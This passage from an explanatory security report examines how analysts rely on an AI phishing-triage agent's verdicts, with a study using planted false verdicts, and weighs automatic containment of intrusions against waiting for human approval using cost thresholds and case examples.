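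The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono made up some false verdicts for it, with plausible explanations. When malicious emails were falsely marked harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed them 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. When harmless emails were falsely marked malicious, the two groups made the same mistake at similar rates (54% with the verdict and 48% without AI, a difference that could be chance). Analysts therefore seemed to rely on the agent more when it called an email harmless.

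Correct verdicts also helped the analysts. Without AI, analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the emails that the agent had correctly classified as harmless, and with it they flagged 14%. Participants were told that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, which means that about 5 of every 100 emails it classified as harmless would be malicious.

| Who reviews the 100 emails | False alarms | Malicious emails missed |
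|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 33 | 0.9 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 13 | 2.3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 5 |

Bono recommends that nobody review the emails the agent dismisses, which is how the Microsoft product works. Analysts mostly agree with these verdicts anyway. In the trial's main calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without AI, and 83% of that gain came from not having to read the dismissed emails. Skipping review may be worthwhile for phishing emails, but it is riskier for intrusion alerts, because one miss can expose the whole customer database and even analysts influenced by the agent's verdicts caught more than half of its misses.

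Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and judging an email is simpler than following an intrusion across several machines. But the finding about reliance agrees with a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The university analysts' screenshots may have helped because they made checking almost effortless.

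### Automatic containment or human approval

AI triage can alert an analyst to a problem sooner, but a person or an automated system still has to stop the intruder. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring all signals makes detection useless.

Whether to contain suspicious activity immediately or wait for a person to review it depends on the chance *p* that the alert is real, the loss *C* from containing something harmless, and the loss *L* that immediate containment would prevent if the alert is real. Immediate containment leads to smaller losses on average when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *L*).

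Suppose that losing the customer database would cost the furniture company $200,000. If nobody is on duty, immediate containment could prevent the whole loss. If an analyst would stop nine out of ten intrusions in time anyway, immediate containment prevents an average loss of only $20,000 per intrusion.

| Automatic action | Cost if wrong | Worth it above, with nobody on duty | Worth it above, with an analyst on duty |
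|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one account for an hour | $100 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Take the shop offline for a day | $5,000 | 2.4% | 20% |

In both situations, an alert with a 2% chance of being real would justify locking the bookkeeper's account but not taking the shop offline. The company has to group repeated alerts before making this calculation, or it will count the same theft several times. The figures also hold only if the containment works.

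Real systems already make many low-impact mistakes. At the supercomputing centre, about 39% of the alerts that software handled automatically concerned legitimate activity (17.5 of the 44.9 percentage points). The software usually responded by blocking an outside address. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if it shut down servers.

Automatic containment can also be hard to undo. In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, software could release an isolated machine, but a person had to release a locked user. They note that full automation is the default setting for automated investigation and response in Microsoft Defender XDR. For blocking rules that customers add themselves, Microsoft recommends running them for 30 days in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. An attacker might also provoke an automatic response, for instance to lock out the administrators who could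 stop the attack.

Some teams give the software more freedom in stages. In a simulated exercise described in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first checked an AI assistant's decisions and later let it handle routine alerts alone. During complex incidents, such as an attack on a conveyor system, the assistant followed predefined steps and people stayed in control. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35% and the time per investigation fell from three hours to one, but analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks. The exercise is only weak evidence of how such a system would work in a real company.

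Human approval is less likely to interrupt legitimate work, but the response has to wait until someone gives it. At the supercomputing centre, approval took nearly three and a half hours, and at Capita it took two and a half days. An analyst who always responded within an hour could still interrupt a 15-hour operation, but would usually be too late to stop an intruder from reaching a second machine.

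For an intrusion that takes hours, the most sensible arrangement is to let software take small, reversible steps immediately, such as locking an account, isolating an office laptop or limiting how many records an account can read. At the same time, it should page a person who can extend the containment or undo it. Decisions that would stop the business, such as closing the shop, can wait for approval if someone is available within the hour. The company has to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for the software to close the shop by itself when nobody is available.

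Paging a person is necessary because a small automatic response may not be enough. Capita's security software took some action automatically after the alert, but the device stayed connected and the attacker carried on.
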